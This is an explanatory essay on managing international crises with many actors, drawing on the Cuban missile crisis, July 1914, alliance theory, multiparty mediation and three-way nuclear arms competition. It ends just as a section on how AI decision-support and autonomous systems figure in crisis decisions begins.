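# Managing international crises with many actors and AI systems

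## What is an international crisis, and what does managing one require?

An international crisis is a short period in which governments see a threat to something they consider vital, think that fighting may break out, and believe they have little time to respond. Crisis management is the effort to protect one's interests during such a period while avoiding a war that nobody wants. Scholars developed most of the theory during the Cold War, with confrontations between two governments in mind, above all the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Crises now involve many more parties, including several nuclear-armed states, private companies, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that sort information, suggest options or act on their own. How well the older theory applies to these crises depends on its assumptions.

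### Crisis, escalation, stability and signal

Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before it changes, and takes them by surprise. Journalists use the word for almost any urgent problem, and scholars long did much the same, which Hermann thought was one reason why studies of one crisis taught so little about the next. He treated the three traits as the axes of a cube, so any event can be placed by how strongly it shows each one. For Washington, the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Cuban missiles of 1962 were high on all three. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 was less of a surprise, because American officials had seen trouble coming and had already discussed an airlift. In such a case, Hermann expected officials to fall back almost reflexively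 on an existing plan. In a true crisis, he expected a few people at the top to bypass normal procedure, rely on analogies because they cannot collect fresh information in time, and do too much or too little.

The International Crisis Behavior project (ICB), a database of crises since 1918 founded by Brecher and Wilkenfeld, kept part of this scheme. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) lists three conditions that a state's top decision-makers must perceive: a threat to basic values, a finite time for response, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities. This definition drops surprise and adds the danger of fighting. A sudden currency collapse could be a crisis under Hermann's definition but not under ICB's, while the Berlin blockade is a crisis under ICB's however many people foresaw it. Hermann himself gave up surprise as a necessary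 condition in 1980, as *Crises in World Politics* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1982) noted. ICB's definition is more useful for anyone trying to avoid war, and surprise is one of the things that can make a crisis harder to manage.

A government can also be in a crisis alone, when it believes it is in one and its adversary does not. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* cites 109 of these "one-sided" cases between 1918 and 1994. It also covers 512 crises up to 2021 and 1,131 instances of a state experiencing one, a little over two states per crisis.

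Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten (2016) add in *Back to the Brink* that whether a move escalates a conflict depends on whether at least one other state thinks it crosses a threshold. Conflicts can escalate upwards, from threats to shots to heavier weapons, or sideways, into a new region or a new field such as cyberattack. Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is inadvertent when a government takes a step it considers harmless but the opponent thinks it crosses a threshold, and accidental when it results from a malfunction or a soldier's mistake. The remedy depends on the cause, since the threat of punishment may stop a leader who is weighing a deliberate step but cannot stop an accident. Sweijs and colleagues recommend clear rules of engagement, tighter operational control and hotlines to guard against accidents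 and misreadings.

Crisis stability means that no side gains by striking first or fears that it must. Suppose a leader counts peace as zero, suffering the enemy's first strike as a loss of 100, and striking first as a loss of 90. Attacking makes sense only if the leader puts the chance of an enemy attack above 90 per cent. Now suppose a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, reducing the loss from striking first to 30. The threshold drops to 30 per cent, and a night of false alarms could raise the leader's estimate above it. The danger has grown because the weapons and their vulnerability have changed, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

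A signal is an act or message meant to show an opponent or ally what a government intends. Because anyone can bluff, leaders try to make their signals costly. They "tie their hands", for instance by making a public promise that would be humiliating to abandon, or they "sink costs" by paying up front for something like a troop deployment. Sweijs and colleagues warn that words fail to convince without supporting action, and that actions are easily misread if leaders don't explain them.

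### George's requirements

In a crisis, protecting an interest conflicts with avoiding war. A government that wanted only peace could concede at once, but if it wanted only to prevail, it would have little reason to hold back. Theory offers poor guidance on how to balance the two aims. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two models. In the deterrence model, crises worsen because threats lack credibility, which implies that governments should be firm. In the spiral model, crises worsen because each side answers provocation with provocation, which implies that governments should be accommodating. The researchers used records of who did what to whom in 475 crises to estimate whether each kind of action tended to shorten or prolong a crisis, and found support for neither model in its classic form.

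The political scientist Alexander George identified seven tests that President John F. Kennedy's advisers had in effect applied to their options over Cuba. He set them out in *Presidential Control of Force* (George, 1967), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) restated them as principles of crisis management. The seven principles overlap and amount to about five demands.

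To manage a crisis, leaders must pursue limited aims with limited means. Kennedy decided early that the Soviet missiles had to leave Cuba and that he would not use the crisis to overthrow Fidel Castro. George's example of failure is Korea, where victory at Inchon in September 1950 led President Harry Truman's administration to adopt a new aim, unifying the country by force, that served no vital American interest. Limiting aims this way works only if leaders can choose their aim before events push them into one, and if the opponent can tell from what he sees that the aim is limited. An ally with larger ambitions can make the opponent doubt that it is.

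The head of government must also authorise and monitor each military step. Truman let General Douglas MacArthur judge whether to press on if Chinese troops appeared. By mid-November Truman's chief advisers were alarmed at how MacArthur had scattered his forces, but, in the historian Richard Neustadt's words, "No one went to Truman because everyone thought someone else should go." A Chinese offensive then forced the United Nations (UN) army into a long retreat. Controlling military action this way requires accurate reports, time for them to reach the head of government and for orders to reach the forces, and a chain of command that includes everyone whose actions matter.

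Military operations need pauses that give the opponent time to take in what has happened, consider a proposal and answer it. A pause is useless if the other side does not recognise it. When Chinese forces in Korea broke off contact in early November 1950, American commanders took the quiet as a sign of second thoughts or modest aims, and resumed the advance. George and colleagues raise the possibility that Peking was giving Washington time to reconsider, though they treat the motive as a mystery. Waiting must also be safe, and it is not when the threat grows daily or when a third party (a state, organisation or company that is not a main opponent but can affect the outcome) uses the lull to act.

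Military moves should match diplomacy, so that the opponent receives one consistent message. During that November Washington was exploring talks at the UN while its general marched towards the Chinese border, so Peking had little reason to believe in the talks. To be consistent, a government has to know what all its parts are doing. George did recognise more than one audience, since his list mentions diplomacy towards "others who may have to be influenced", but his scheme still assumes one government sending messages mainly to one opponent.

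Finally, the opponent needs a way out. Force should not hurt them so badly that they must retaliate immediately, and they need an outcome they can accept. Designing one requires understanding their domestic politics, which outsiders seldom know well, and the leader offering a concession must have the power to make it.

George did not think this was easy. He distinguished "gross military capabilities", which the United States had plenty of, from "usable options", which it often lacked, and warned that a long crisis quickly uses up the controllable options.

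### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed building work in the Cuban countryside. The next day, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recognised launch sites for Soviet missiles that could hit much of the United States. On 16 October President Kennedy gathered his advisers in a group that became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). They kept the discovery secret for six days, which let them argue in private and change their minds.

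Many of them first wanted an air strike. Planning studies then showed that it would take a massive bombardment of airfields, air defences and warhead stores as well as the missile sites, that some missiles might survive and fire, and that an invasion would probably follow. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later cited an estimate of 25,000 Cuban civilian deaths. The bombs would also have killed Soviet personnel and put the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, under pressure to retaliate. A naval blockade, which the administration called a "quarantine", did nothing about the missiles already on the island, but it could begin without a shot and let Khrushchev avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. George judged that the air strike failed five of the seven tests, while the blockade passed four and was doubtful on two. The blockade's great drawback was that it allowed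 time for work on the missile sites to continue. By 6 a.m. on 27 October, five of the six medium-range sites that the CIA was reporting on appeared operational.

Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles and the blockade on television at 7 p.m. on 22 October, and the blockade took effect at 10 a.m. on the 24th. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a day-by-day account, by the time Khrushchev met the Soviet leadership on 25 October he had decided to withdraw at least some of the missiles. If so, the two sides took three more days to reach an outcome that Khrushchev had already accepted in outline, and the worst incidents happened during that time.

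Slow messages contributed to the trouble. The two leaders exchanged ten letters during the crisis, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). On 26 October Khrushchev (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, credited Kennedy with "some understanding of the situation" and offered to remove the missiles if the United States lifted the blockade and promised not to invade Cuba. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy translated it and dated its telegram 7 p.m. The White House received the letter at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, according to JFK: The Last Speech, eleven and a half hours after it reached the embassy. The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter in which Khrushchev also demanded the dismantling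 of American missile bases in Turkey. The ExComm now had two different offers and could only guess whether Khrushchev had increased his demands or lost control of his government. Both sides broadcast messages because it saved hours, and the delays became a standard argument for the hotline that the two governments set up in 1963.

Meanwhile, people far from either capital were making decisions. On 27 October an American U-2 on an air-sampling flight near the North Pole strayed over Soviet territory, and both sides sent up fighters. A Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had ordered the launch without asking Moscow. The CIA had advised that morning that Cuban forces were under orders not to engage unless attacked, yet Cuban gunners fired on low-flying American aircraft that day. American destroyers dropped practice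 charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer aboard later recalled that the captain, out of touch with Moscow, ordered the torpedo readied before his colleagues calmed him. Historians still disagree about how close he came to firing it.

Leaders were sometimes slow to learn even what their own radar operators knew. JFK: The Last Speech reports that nuclear-armed American bombers repeatedly flew towards the Soviet border and turned away, and that Khrushchev heard of it only a day or two later. Other facts took decades to emerge. The ExComm did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Much of this came out when veterans of all three governments compared memories at meetings such as the Havana conference that Arms Control Today (2002)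 covered.

The settlement had a public part and a secret part. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy replied in writing to the first of Khrushchev's two offers and promised to end the blockade and not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Robert Kennedy then told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided Moscow never presented this as part of a bargain. Most of the ExComm did not know about the promise on Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the public terms over Radio Moscow at 9 a.m. Washington time on 28 October. The United States "quietly removed" the missiles from Turkey the following spring, according to Atomic Archive's *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

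Secrecy also distorted the theory of crisis management. George wrote in 1967 from memoirs and histories that left out the Turkish trade, and he named the no-invasion pledge as the "carrot" in Kennedy's strategy. Anyone who learned crisis management from these early accounts would have overrated pressure and underrated concession. Kennedy offered Khrushchev more than George knew, and he could do so only because Washington was able to trade away weapons in a third country without telling that country's government.

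Turkey's role is one of several reasons to doubt that the Cuban missile crisis was ever a contest between only two states. The American missiles there were part of the defences of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the Western military alliance, and Kennedy's advisers feared that openly trading them for the Soviet missiles in Cuba would persuade every ally that Washington would sell it out. Cuba mattered still more. The JFK Library records that Castro urged Khrushchev, in a private letter of 26 October, to launch a nuclear first strike if the Americans invaded. He later refused to let inspectors onto the island. The chronology in Chang and Kornbluh's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1998) continues well into November because a dispute over Soviet IL-28 bombers in Cuba outlasted the agreement on the missiles. In the terms of *Crises in World Politics*, Cuba was a "crisis actor", a state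 whose own leaders perceived threat, time pressure and the likelihood of fighting. Turkey was closer to an "involved actor", which takes part without being in that position itself.

International organisations were useful to both sides. The Organization of American States endorsed the blockade on 23 October, which gave Washington legal cover. U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, asked Khrushchev to keep his ships away from the blockade line and Kennedy to avoid a clash, and each could agree to a request from the UN more easily than to a demand from the other. *TWE Remembers*, a history series from the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts how the American navy boarded and inspected the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered ship under Soviet charter. It also describes how the television reporter John Scali became a go-between when Aleksander Fomin of the Soviet embassy approached him with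 a possible solution. The ExComm took this as a message from Khrushchev, but Soviet accounts published later suggest that Fomin had no instructions from Moscow.

### The objection that nobody can manage a crisis

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, took part in the ExComm's meetings and eventually said that "managing crises" was the wrong term because "you can't manage them." *Rethinking Crisis Management in a World of Multiple Nuclear Adversaries*, the outline for a panel at the British International Studies Association's June 2026 conference, quotes the remark and asks whether it applies even more now that there are several nuclear rivalries and new technologies such as AI.

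Lebow (1988) developed this doubt into a theory in *Nuclear Crisis Management: A Dangerous Illusion*. He started from the outbreak of the First World War, for which he gives three causes. Pre-emption means attacking because one expects to be attacked. Loss of control means that armed forces and their plans run ahead of the leaders. Miscalculated escalation means crossing a line in the belief that the opponent will tolerate it. Lebow held that all three also threatened the superpowers, and that stress had made leaders behave erratically in past crises. The Cuban missile crisis involved the last two, since the events of 27 October showed loss of control on both sides and Khrushchev misjudged what Washington would tolerate when he sent the missiles. Lebow worried that leaders who think they can manage a crisis may be readier to enter one. According to Bunk's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak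 of Nuclear War*, a review of the historian Serhii Plokhy's book on the crisis, Plokhy is also unconvinced that a steady president got things right, and emphasizes hubris and political agendas.

This goes too far if it means that nothing the leaders did made a difference. The ExComm had expected to bomb an anti-aircraft missile site if a U-2 was lost, but Kennedy held back when Anderson died. Khrushchev did not follow Castro's advice. In *Surviving the Unmanageable*, Wheeler and Williams take up Lebow's charge and agree that crisis management is now fragile "if not illusory", but they read the Cold War as showing that empathy, restraint and clear communication helped to keep crises from turning nuclear. They conclude that governments should put more effort into preventing crises than into handling them well.

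We cannot tell from the historical record how much skill, rather than luck, explains peaceful outcomes. Sweijs and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the 440 crises between the end of the First World War and 2002 involved no violence, but that figure does not distinguish crises that were managed well from those that stayed peaceful by luck or because neither side wanted to fight. Cuba is a single case that ended well. The most defensible reading is that the leaders' restraint made a peaceful outcome possible but that luck also mattered, and that the same restraint might have made little difference if an encounter at sea had gone worse. Leaders can lower the risk by following George's requirements, but they cannot fully control the outcome.

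International crises today involve three kinds of participants: states, organisations and AI systems. States still own most of the weapons and sign the agreements. Organisations inside states, such as intelligence services and military commands, have their own information and habits. Organisations outside states include alliances, the UN, armed groups, and companies that run satellites, networks and AI services. AI systems belong to states or organisations, but they can give leaders assessments that no official wrote and, in some cases, act without a person approving each step.

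## What changes when more than two states take part?

A crisis between two governments involves one relationship, while a crisis among six involves fifteen. A group of n actors forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each actor can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. The nine states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) form 36 pairs. A tenth nuclear state would add nine more, one with each of the current nine.

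The number of pairs is only a rough guide to difficulty. Most pairs matter little in any one crisis. France and Pakistan, for instance, have no quarrel likely to lead to war. But the pairs that do matter affect one another. Germany's best policy toward Russia may depend on what Britain will do, while Britain waits to see what Germany does. With six governments, one government's decision may lead the other five to revise theirs, so the pauses that George recommended achieve less.

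The crisis of July 1914 had six main parties. Germany and Austria-Hungary were allies, as were France and Russia. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector, and Britain was on friendly terms with France and Russia but had not promised to fight for them. In Sarajevo on 28 June, Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On 5 and 6 July German leaders promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did about Serbia. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July with 48 hours to answer, rejected a largely conciliatory reply on the 25th and declared war on the 28th. Russia ordered general mobilisation, the call-up of its whole army, on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on the 3rd, and Britain declared war on Germany on the 4th, after German troops entered Belgium. Herwig (2011), in *Military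 Doomsday Machine*, counts 29 nations that eventually took part in the war.

Vienna timed its ultimatum so that French and Russian leaders could not plan a response face to face. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, was visiting St Petersburg from 20 to 23 July, and Austro-Hungarian officials waited until he was leaving. He then spent most of the next six days at sea, so ambassadors and deputies had to speak for France.

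### One signal, several audiences

A government that sends a signal to its opponent also sends it to everyone else watching. A move that reassures the opponent may frighten an ally, and a promise to the ally may look to the opponent like preparation for war. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy avoided this problem only by keeping secret his offer to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Throughout July 1914, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, feared that a firm promise to France would encourage Paris and St Petersburg to take risks, and that a firm refusal would encourage Berlin. His cabinet was also divided, so he could not have promised much. He stayed vague with everyone until 29 July, when he told the German ambassador that Britain might not be able to stand aside if Germany and France went to war. By then Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia, and German leaders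 had spent weeks hoping that Britain would stay neutral.

Russia had a similar difficulty with its army, which it could not use to threaten Austria-Hungary without also threatening Austria-Hungary's ally, Germany. On 29 July it ordered a partial mobilisation in the districts that would face Austria-Hungary and assured Berlin that the measure was not directed at Germany. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned the same day that further Russian mobilisation would oblige Germany to mobilise too. Germany's war plan relied on Russia being slow to assemble its forces, so a mobilisation meant to put pressure on Vienna also used up time that German generals were counting on.

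An audience can also hold a government back. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied the opening moves of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They recorded whether the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's next move were violent, and tested how military strength, alliances and domestic conditions affected these choices. They conclude that a crisis is more likely to stay non-violent when a government can appeal to its adversary's allies and public, who would rather avoid a disproportionate escalation. If the government starts with force, those allies can instead make violence more likely, because they may worry that a partner who backs down will invite further challenges.

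Whether a large audience calms a crisis depends partly on who appears to have started it. In 1914 Austria-Hungary had some sympathy at first because its heir had just been murdered, but it lost much of that sympathy when other governments read its ultimatum to Serbia and then Serbia's reply.

### Chain gangs and passed bucks

Allies can pull a state into a war, or tempt it to leave the fighting to others. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that a world of several great powers is prone to both errors. Allies of similar strength need one another to survive, so a government cannot restrain a reckless partner by threatening to stay out of a war. Waltz's example was 1914. In the 1930s, each of Germany's opponents hoped that somebody else would stop Hitler, which is called "buck-passing". Waltz thought that two superpowers would avoid both errors, because neither needs its smaller allies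 to survive and no smaller ally could take on the rival superpower alone.

This theory predicts opposite mistakes from the same conditions, so a government can't tell which one to guard against. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) added a second factor, whether leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. If leaders think attackers win quickly, they expect an ally to collapse unless they join in at once, so they commit unconditionally. If they think a defender can hold out, they can wait while others wear the aggressor down.

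Before 1914, most European leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win. The Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for a war on two fronts, called for a rapid knockout blow against France followed by a campaign against Russia, so a war in eastern Europe was certain to spread west. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia in the first weeks, which made Germany depend more on Austria-Hungary's army and helps explain the promise of 5 and 6 July. On 1 August the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, briefly believed that Britain and France might stay out and asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him it could not be done.

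France had tied itself to Russia in the same way. Russia had given it only lukewarm support against Germany in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and French leaders decided that abandonment was a greater danger than entanglement in the Balkans. In November 1912, when Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army over Serbia's gains against Turkey, Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. Christensen and Snyder found that the French were then keener than the Russians on Russian military measures. Some French officials even thought a war over the Balkans desirable, since Russia would be certain to fight.

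In 1914, governments also tried to shift the job of restraining allies onto each other. On 26 July the German ambassador in Paris asked France to calm Russia, and the French minister in charge replied that Germany should calm Austria-Hungary. Each government had some influence over its own ally but risked losing that ally if it used that influence. George's principle that the head of government must control military moves covers only that government's own forces, but in a crisis between alliances, an ally may make the most dangerous move.

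Christensen and Snyder also argue that leaders misjudged the military balance both times. Trenches and machine guns favoured the defender in 1914. The attacker was much better placed by the late 1930s, but people who remembered the trenches expected any offensive to stall. This makes the theory harder to use during a crisis, because it depends on what other governments believe about a war nobody has fought yet. The theory also rests mainly on the two cases it was built to explain. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies it to American alliances in Asia and expects rivalry between Washington and Beijing to leave allies less room to hedge.

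### Who has to agree, and who can interfere

A settlement needs the consent of everyone who could wreck it. If each party to a draft agreement independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it, the chance that all accept is 81 per cent with two parties but only 53 per cent with six. Real governments' decisions are not independent, because they watch one another. One important acceptance may lead others to accept, and a single refusal can give everyone else a reason to wait.

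On 28 July, after reading Serbia's reply, the Kaiser decided that there was no longer any reason for war and suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, stop there and negotiate. The plan could work only if Serbia tolerated the loss of its capital, Russia suspended its military preparations, Austria-Hungary halted its army, and the other three powers pressed their partners to accept. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day. Bethmann Hollweg passed the idea on late and in a weakened form, and did not press it hard until the night of 29–30 July. On 30 July Moltke was urging Austria-Hungary's chief of staff to mobilise against Russia immediately. Count Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, reportedly asked whether Moltke or Bethmann was in charge in Berlin.

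A third party can also start or prolong a crisis between two others. Gavrilo Princip, who assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary in June 1914, belonged to a small group of young conspirators whom officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped to arm. Historians still debate how much Serbia's prime minister knew. Austria-Hungary held the Serbian state responsible, and within five weeks of the assassination its ally Germany was at war with Russia, Serbia's protector. Austria-Hungary itself declared war on Russia on 6 August, five days after Germany did.

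States often use armed groups as proxies to fight partly on their behalf. Wilkenfeld and Quinn (2019), in *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises*, estimated how proxies affected crises between 1990 and 2015. Crises with proxies were mediated more often than those without, at 69 per cent against 35, but ended in a formal agreement less often, at about 13 per cent against 35. They argue that this is because proxies want a few specific things, often at somebody else's direct expense, and because patrons only partly control them.

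These figures are preliminary, and proxies may be more common in conflicts that were already hard to settle. The same study suggests that indirect action can limit fighting at the start. The main response escalated to violence in only 9 of the 34 crises that began with a "gray zone" act, one that is ambiguous or covert and falls short of open war. A government that is unsure who attacked it, or why, has reason to be careful. So a proxy may make a crisis less likely to escalate early on but harder to end.

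Mediators could begin with a few essential parties and bring in the rest later. Wilkenfeld and Quinn describe one such proposal for the conflict in Ukraine, made before Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, in which Washington and Moscow would have settled matters first and sidelined both Kyiv and the rebels. A bargain is easier to find with fewer parties, but those left out may obstruct it, as Castro did over inspections, or use violence to spoil it. Mediators can reduce that risk by including some of the absent parties' wishes in the terms.

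### Did anyone choose the war of 1914?

The value of July 1914 as a lesson in crisis management depends on whether the war was a blunder. Lebow's account implies that better management might have prevented it. The German historian Fritz Fischer placed the main responsibility on German leaders and their ambitions, and if he was right, better communication would have helped less. Christensen and Snyder note that even Fischer's followers accept that Germany did not want a world war and stumbled into one through misguided attempts to make itself secure.

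In Herwig's account, the war resulted from a series of linked choices, and the people who made them in every capital recognised the dangers. The political scientist Jack Levy asked whether leaders' interests and constraints explained the war better than their mismanagement of the crisis. He concluded that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, given the alliances, the leaders' interests and each state's domestic troubles. Leaders had a little room to manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on.

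These accounts can mostly be reconciled. Vienna chose a local war, Berlin chose to risk a European one, and Russia and France chose to risk war rather than back down. Few of them wanted the war that followed. Each government acted deliberately, but the result of its decision also depended on what five others decided. Better management might have helped at particular points, for example if Grey had given his warning a week earlier or Berlin had pressed Vienna on 28 July, but it could not have removed the Austro-Hungarian leaders' wish to crush Serbia.

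The number of parties cannot be the whole explanation either. Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before*, ask why crises in 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 did not lead to a great-power war, although international and domestic conditions were similar. Part of their answer is that the Balkan crises of 1912–13 changed the region's alliances and balance of power, which affected the security of the great powers. The assassination of Franz Ferdinand also mattered, since he had been one of the strongest opponents of war with Serbia. In 1912 Russian ministers believed that Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary, and they concluded from a review of their own supplies that they could not fight. The same powers were involved in 1914, but these restraints were gone.

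### What larger samples show

Statistics on the number of participants are hard to interpret because serious crises attract participants. If crises with more states are more violent, the extra states may have caused the violence or joined because of it. Crises with many participants are also fairly rare in the ICB database, so there are few to compare.

One way around this problem is to look at how power and alliances were arranged before a crisis began, as Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* does for the major powers between 1816 and 1965. Wars tended to be smaller when military and economic power was concentrated in two states, but war was more likely when alliances divided the major powers into two opposing blocs. These are correlations from a period with few major powers, mostly before nuclear weapons. They suggest that Europe in 1914 had a bad combination, with power spread among several states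 and alliances divided into two camps. On this evidence, a world of many powers with loose and overlapping ties could be less prone to war than a world of two blocs, although its wars might be larger.

A crisis with more participants also has more potential mediators. In *Mediating complex crises*, Beardsley, Quinn and Wilkenfeld (2019) found that mediation is more likely when a crisis has many actors and when it involves both states and armed groups. They also found that mediators were not much less able to bring about an agreement or calm hostilities in these crises than in others. Since mediators tend to take on the hardest cases, this is a strong reason to think that large crises can be managed.

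A crisis with many parties may be manageable, but having many mediators can be a handicap. In research that Wilkenfeld and Quinn review, Menninga found that adding mediators reduces the chances of coordination and of agreement.

Vuković's *International Multiparty Mediation and Conflict Management* explains why the results of multiparty mediation vary so much. Several mediators can pool their resources, share the costs and take turns, each stepping in when its influence is greatest. They lose these advantages if they want different outcomes, because they send the parties mixed messages. Vuković cites Böhmelt's statistical finding that cooperation among mediators makes them more effective, but he points out that cooperation can change during a single negotiation. A mediator may join in good faith and later decide that it gains more by dropping out.

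In the early 1990s the UN, Russia and a group of Western states tried to settle the conflict between Georgia and its breakaway region of Abkhazia. Russia helped bring about a ceasefire, and Russian troops then served as the peacekeepers. Russia wanted to keep its influence over Georgia, while the Western states encouraged Georgia's hopes, including that of joining NATO. The ceasefire never led to a peace settlement, and in August 2008 Georgia and Russia went to war. In the former Yugoslavia, mediating governments often disagreed about policy, and the warring parties learned to doubt the mediators' promises and threats.

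Vuković studied five other cases, in Tajikistan, Namibia, Cambodia, Kosovo and Sri Lanka, and identified three things that can bring back a mediator that has dropped out. Events elsewhere may change its priorities, the fighting may do too much harm to the side it supports, or the other mediators may offer it something. All of these can take months or years, so the findings are less useful for a crisis that lasts days.

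The mediators of 1914 had less than a week. On 26 July Grey proposed a conference of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, the powers less directly involved. France and Italy agreed. Germany declined on the 27th, arguing in part that direct talks between Vienna and St Petersburg would be better, but Vienna refused those talks on the 28th. That same day the Kaiser proposed that Austrian troops halt in Belgrade, and on the 29th the Tsar suggested sending the dispute to the international court at The Hague. Each of these proposals came from a government with an ally or friend in the dispute, and each new one gave Vienna a reason to delay answering the last.

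### The three-power nuclear problem

Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty, and their numbers can be estimated. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates the number of warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026. The estimates include deployed and stored warheads but not retired ones.

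| State | Military stockpile | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | about 34 |

Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal forces, but three states cannot each match the other two combined. If their arsenals are a, b and c, they would need a = b + c, b = a + c and c = a + b. Adding these equations gives a + b + c = 2(a + b + c), which is possible only if all three arsenals are zero.

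The problem remains even if only the United States wants to match both rivals combined and Russia wants only to equal the United States. The United States would need 5,020 warheads to match the present Russian and Chinese stockpiles. Russia would then build up to 5,020, and the American target would rise to 5,640. Each round adds as many warheads as China has, and China's stockpile is growing.

No government has adopted this rule in such a crude form, but it shows why a force sized to deter two rivals looks excessive to each of them. Jaworek, Melamed and colleagues (2025) write in *Navigating Disruption in the Global Nuclear Order*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, that officials in Washington increasingly treat Russia and China as a single three-sided problem. Moscow and Beijing still see their nuclear relations with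 the United States as bilateral, so each compares the whole American force with its own. Jaworek and colleagues expect that both would be suspicious of even a clear explanation from Washington.

Whether the United States needs a larger force depends on what the weapons are for. If their purpose is to threaten unbearable retaliation, the size of the opponent's arsenal hardly matters so long as enough American warheads would survive an attack. Suppose 300 surviving warheads would be enough to deter each of two rivals, Russia and China. The United States has about 1,370 on ballistic missiles alone, so it could lose more than half of them and still have the 600 it would need. But if the purpose is also to destroy the opponent's weapons before they can be fired, the United States needs more warheads as China builds more missile silos, because each silo is another target. SIPRI's *Increasing focus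 on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that American advocates of more deployed warheads cite China's build-up. It also points out that even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

The ability to destroy an opponent's weapons also does the most harm to crisis stability. American planners may regard part of their force as a reserve against Russia, but Chinese leaders could not count on it staying in reserve during a crisis over Taiwan. They would have to consider a first strike by the whole American force, which has almost three deployed warheads for every warhead China owns. The natural remedy is to be able to launch before the incoming missiles land. Kristensen and Korda report a Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command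 centre within three or four minutes. China reaffirmed in November 2025 that it would not use nuclear weapons first, but a policy of launching on warning would still make a false alarm more dangerous.

The problem of several audiences is especially acute here. If the United States disperses its bombers to warn Russia during a crisis in Europe, Chinese officers will also see the bombers leave their bases. Washington might then have to reassure Beijing without weakening its message to Moscow, and it would have to worry that one rival might exploit its confrontation with the other. Governments also have less information for interpreting such moves than they used to, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, ending a source of official data on deployed forces.

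Russia can count the American, British and French arsenals together. Britain has 225 warheads and France 290, and in July 2025 the two governments declared that their nuclear forces "can be coordinated". Adding the American stockpile brings the total to 4,215, close to Russia's 4,400. The Franco-British agreement is partly a response to European doubts about American protection, and similar doubts have led people in several allied capitals to discuss acquiring their own nuclear weapons. Measures that reassure these allies also increase the number of warheads Russia has to count.

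China, India and Pakistan form a second triangle. India is increasingly designing weapons that can reach all of China, according to SIPRI, while still planning for a war with Pakistan, which has about 170 warheads to India's 190. Pakistani leaders have to judge India's force by what it could do to them, whatever its intended target. A US build-up could therefore lead China, then India, then Pakistan to build up too. India and Pakistan fought a brief armed conflict as recently as May 2025.

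## What do AI systems do in crisis decisions today?

The more states a government watches, the more satellite images, intercepted messages and news reports its analysts have to review. Armed forces have bought AI largely to cope with that volume. Most of it is decision-support software, which sorts information, makes assessments or suggests options to decision-makers. A smaller share is autonomous systems, which select and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

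Governments describe some of the AI systems used in crisis decisions in orders and press releases, though a press release gives only a ministry's claims about a system and seldom shows how well it works. Journalists and researchers report on others from leaked papers and interviews. Anything else has to be inferred from purchases, research papers and doctrine. The United States publishes far more than its rivals, so most documented cases are American, even if another state relies on AI more.

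### From sensor to order

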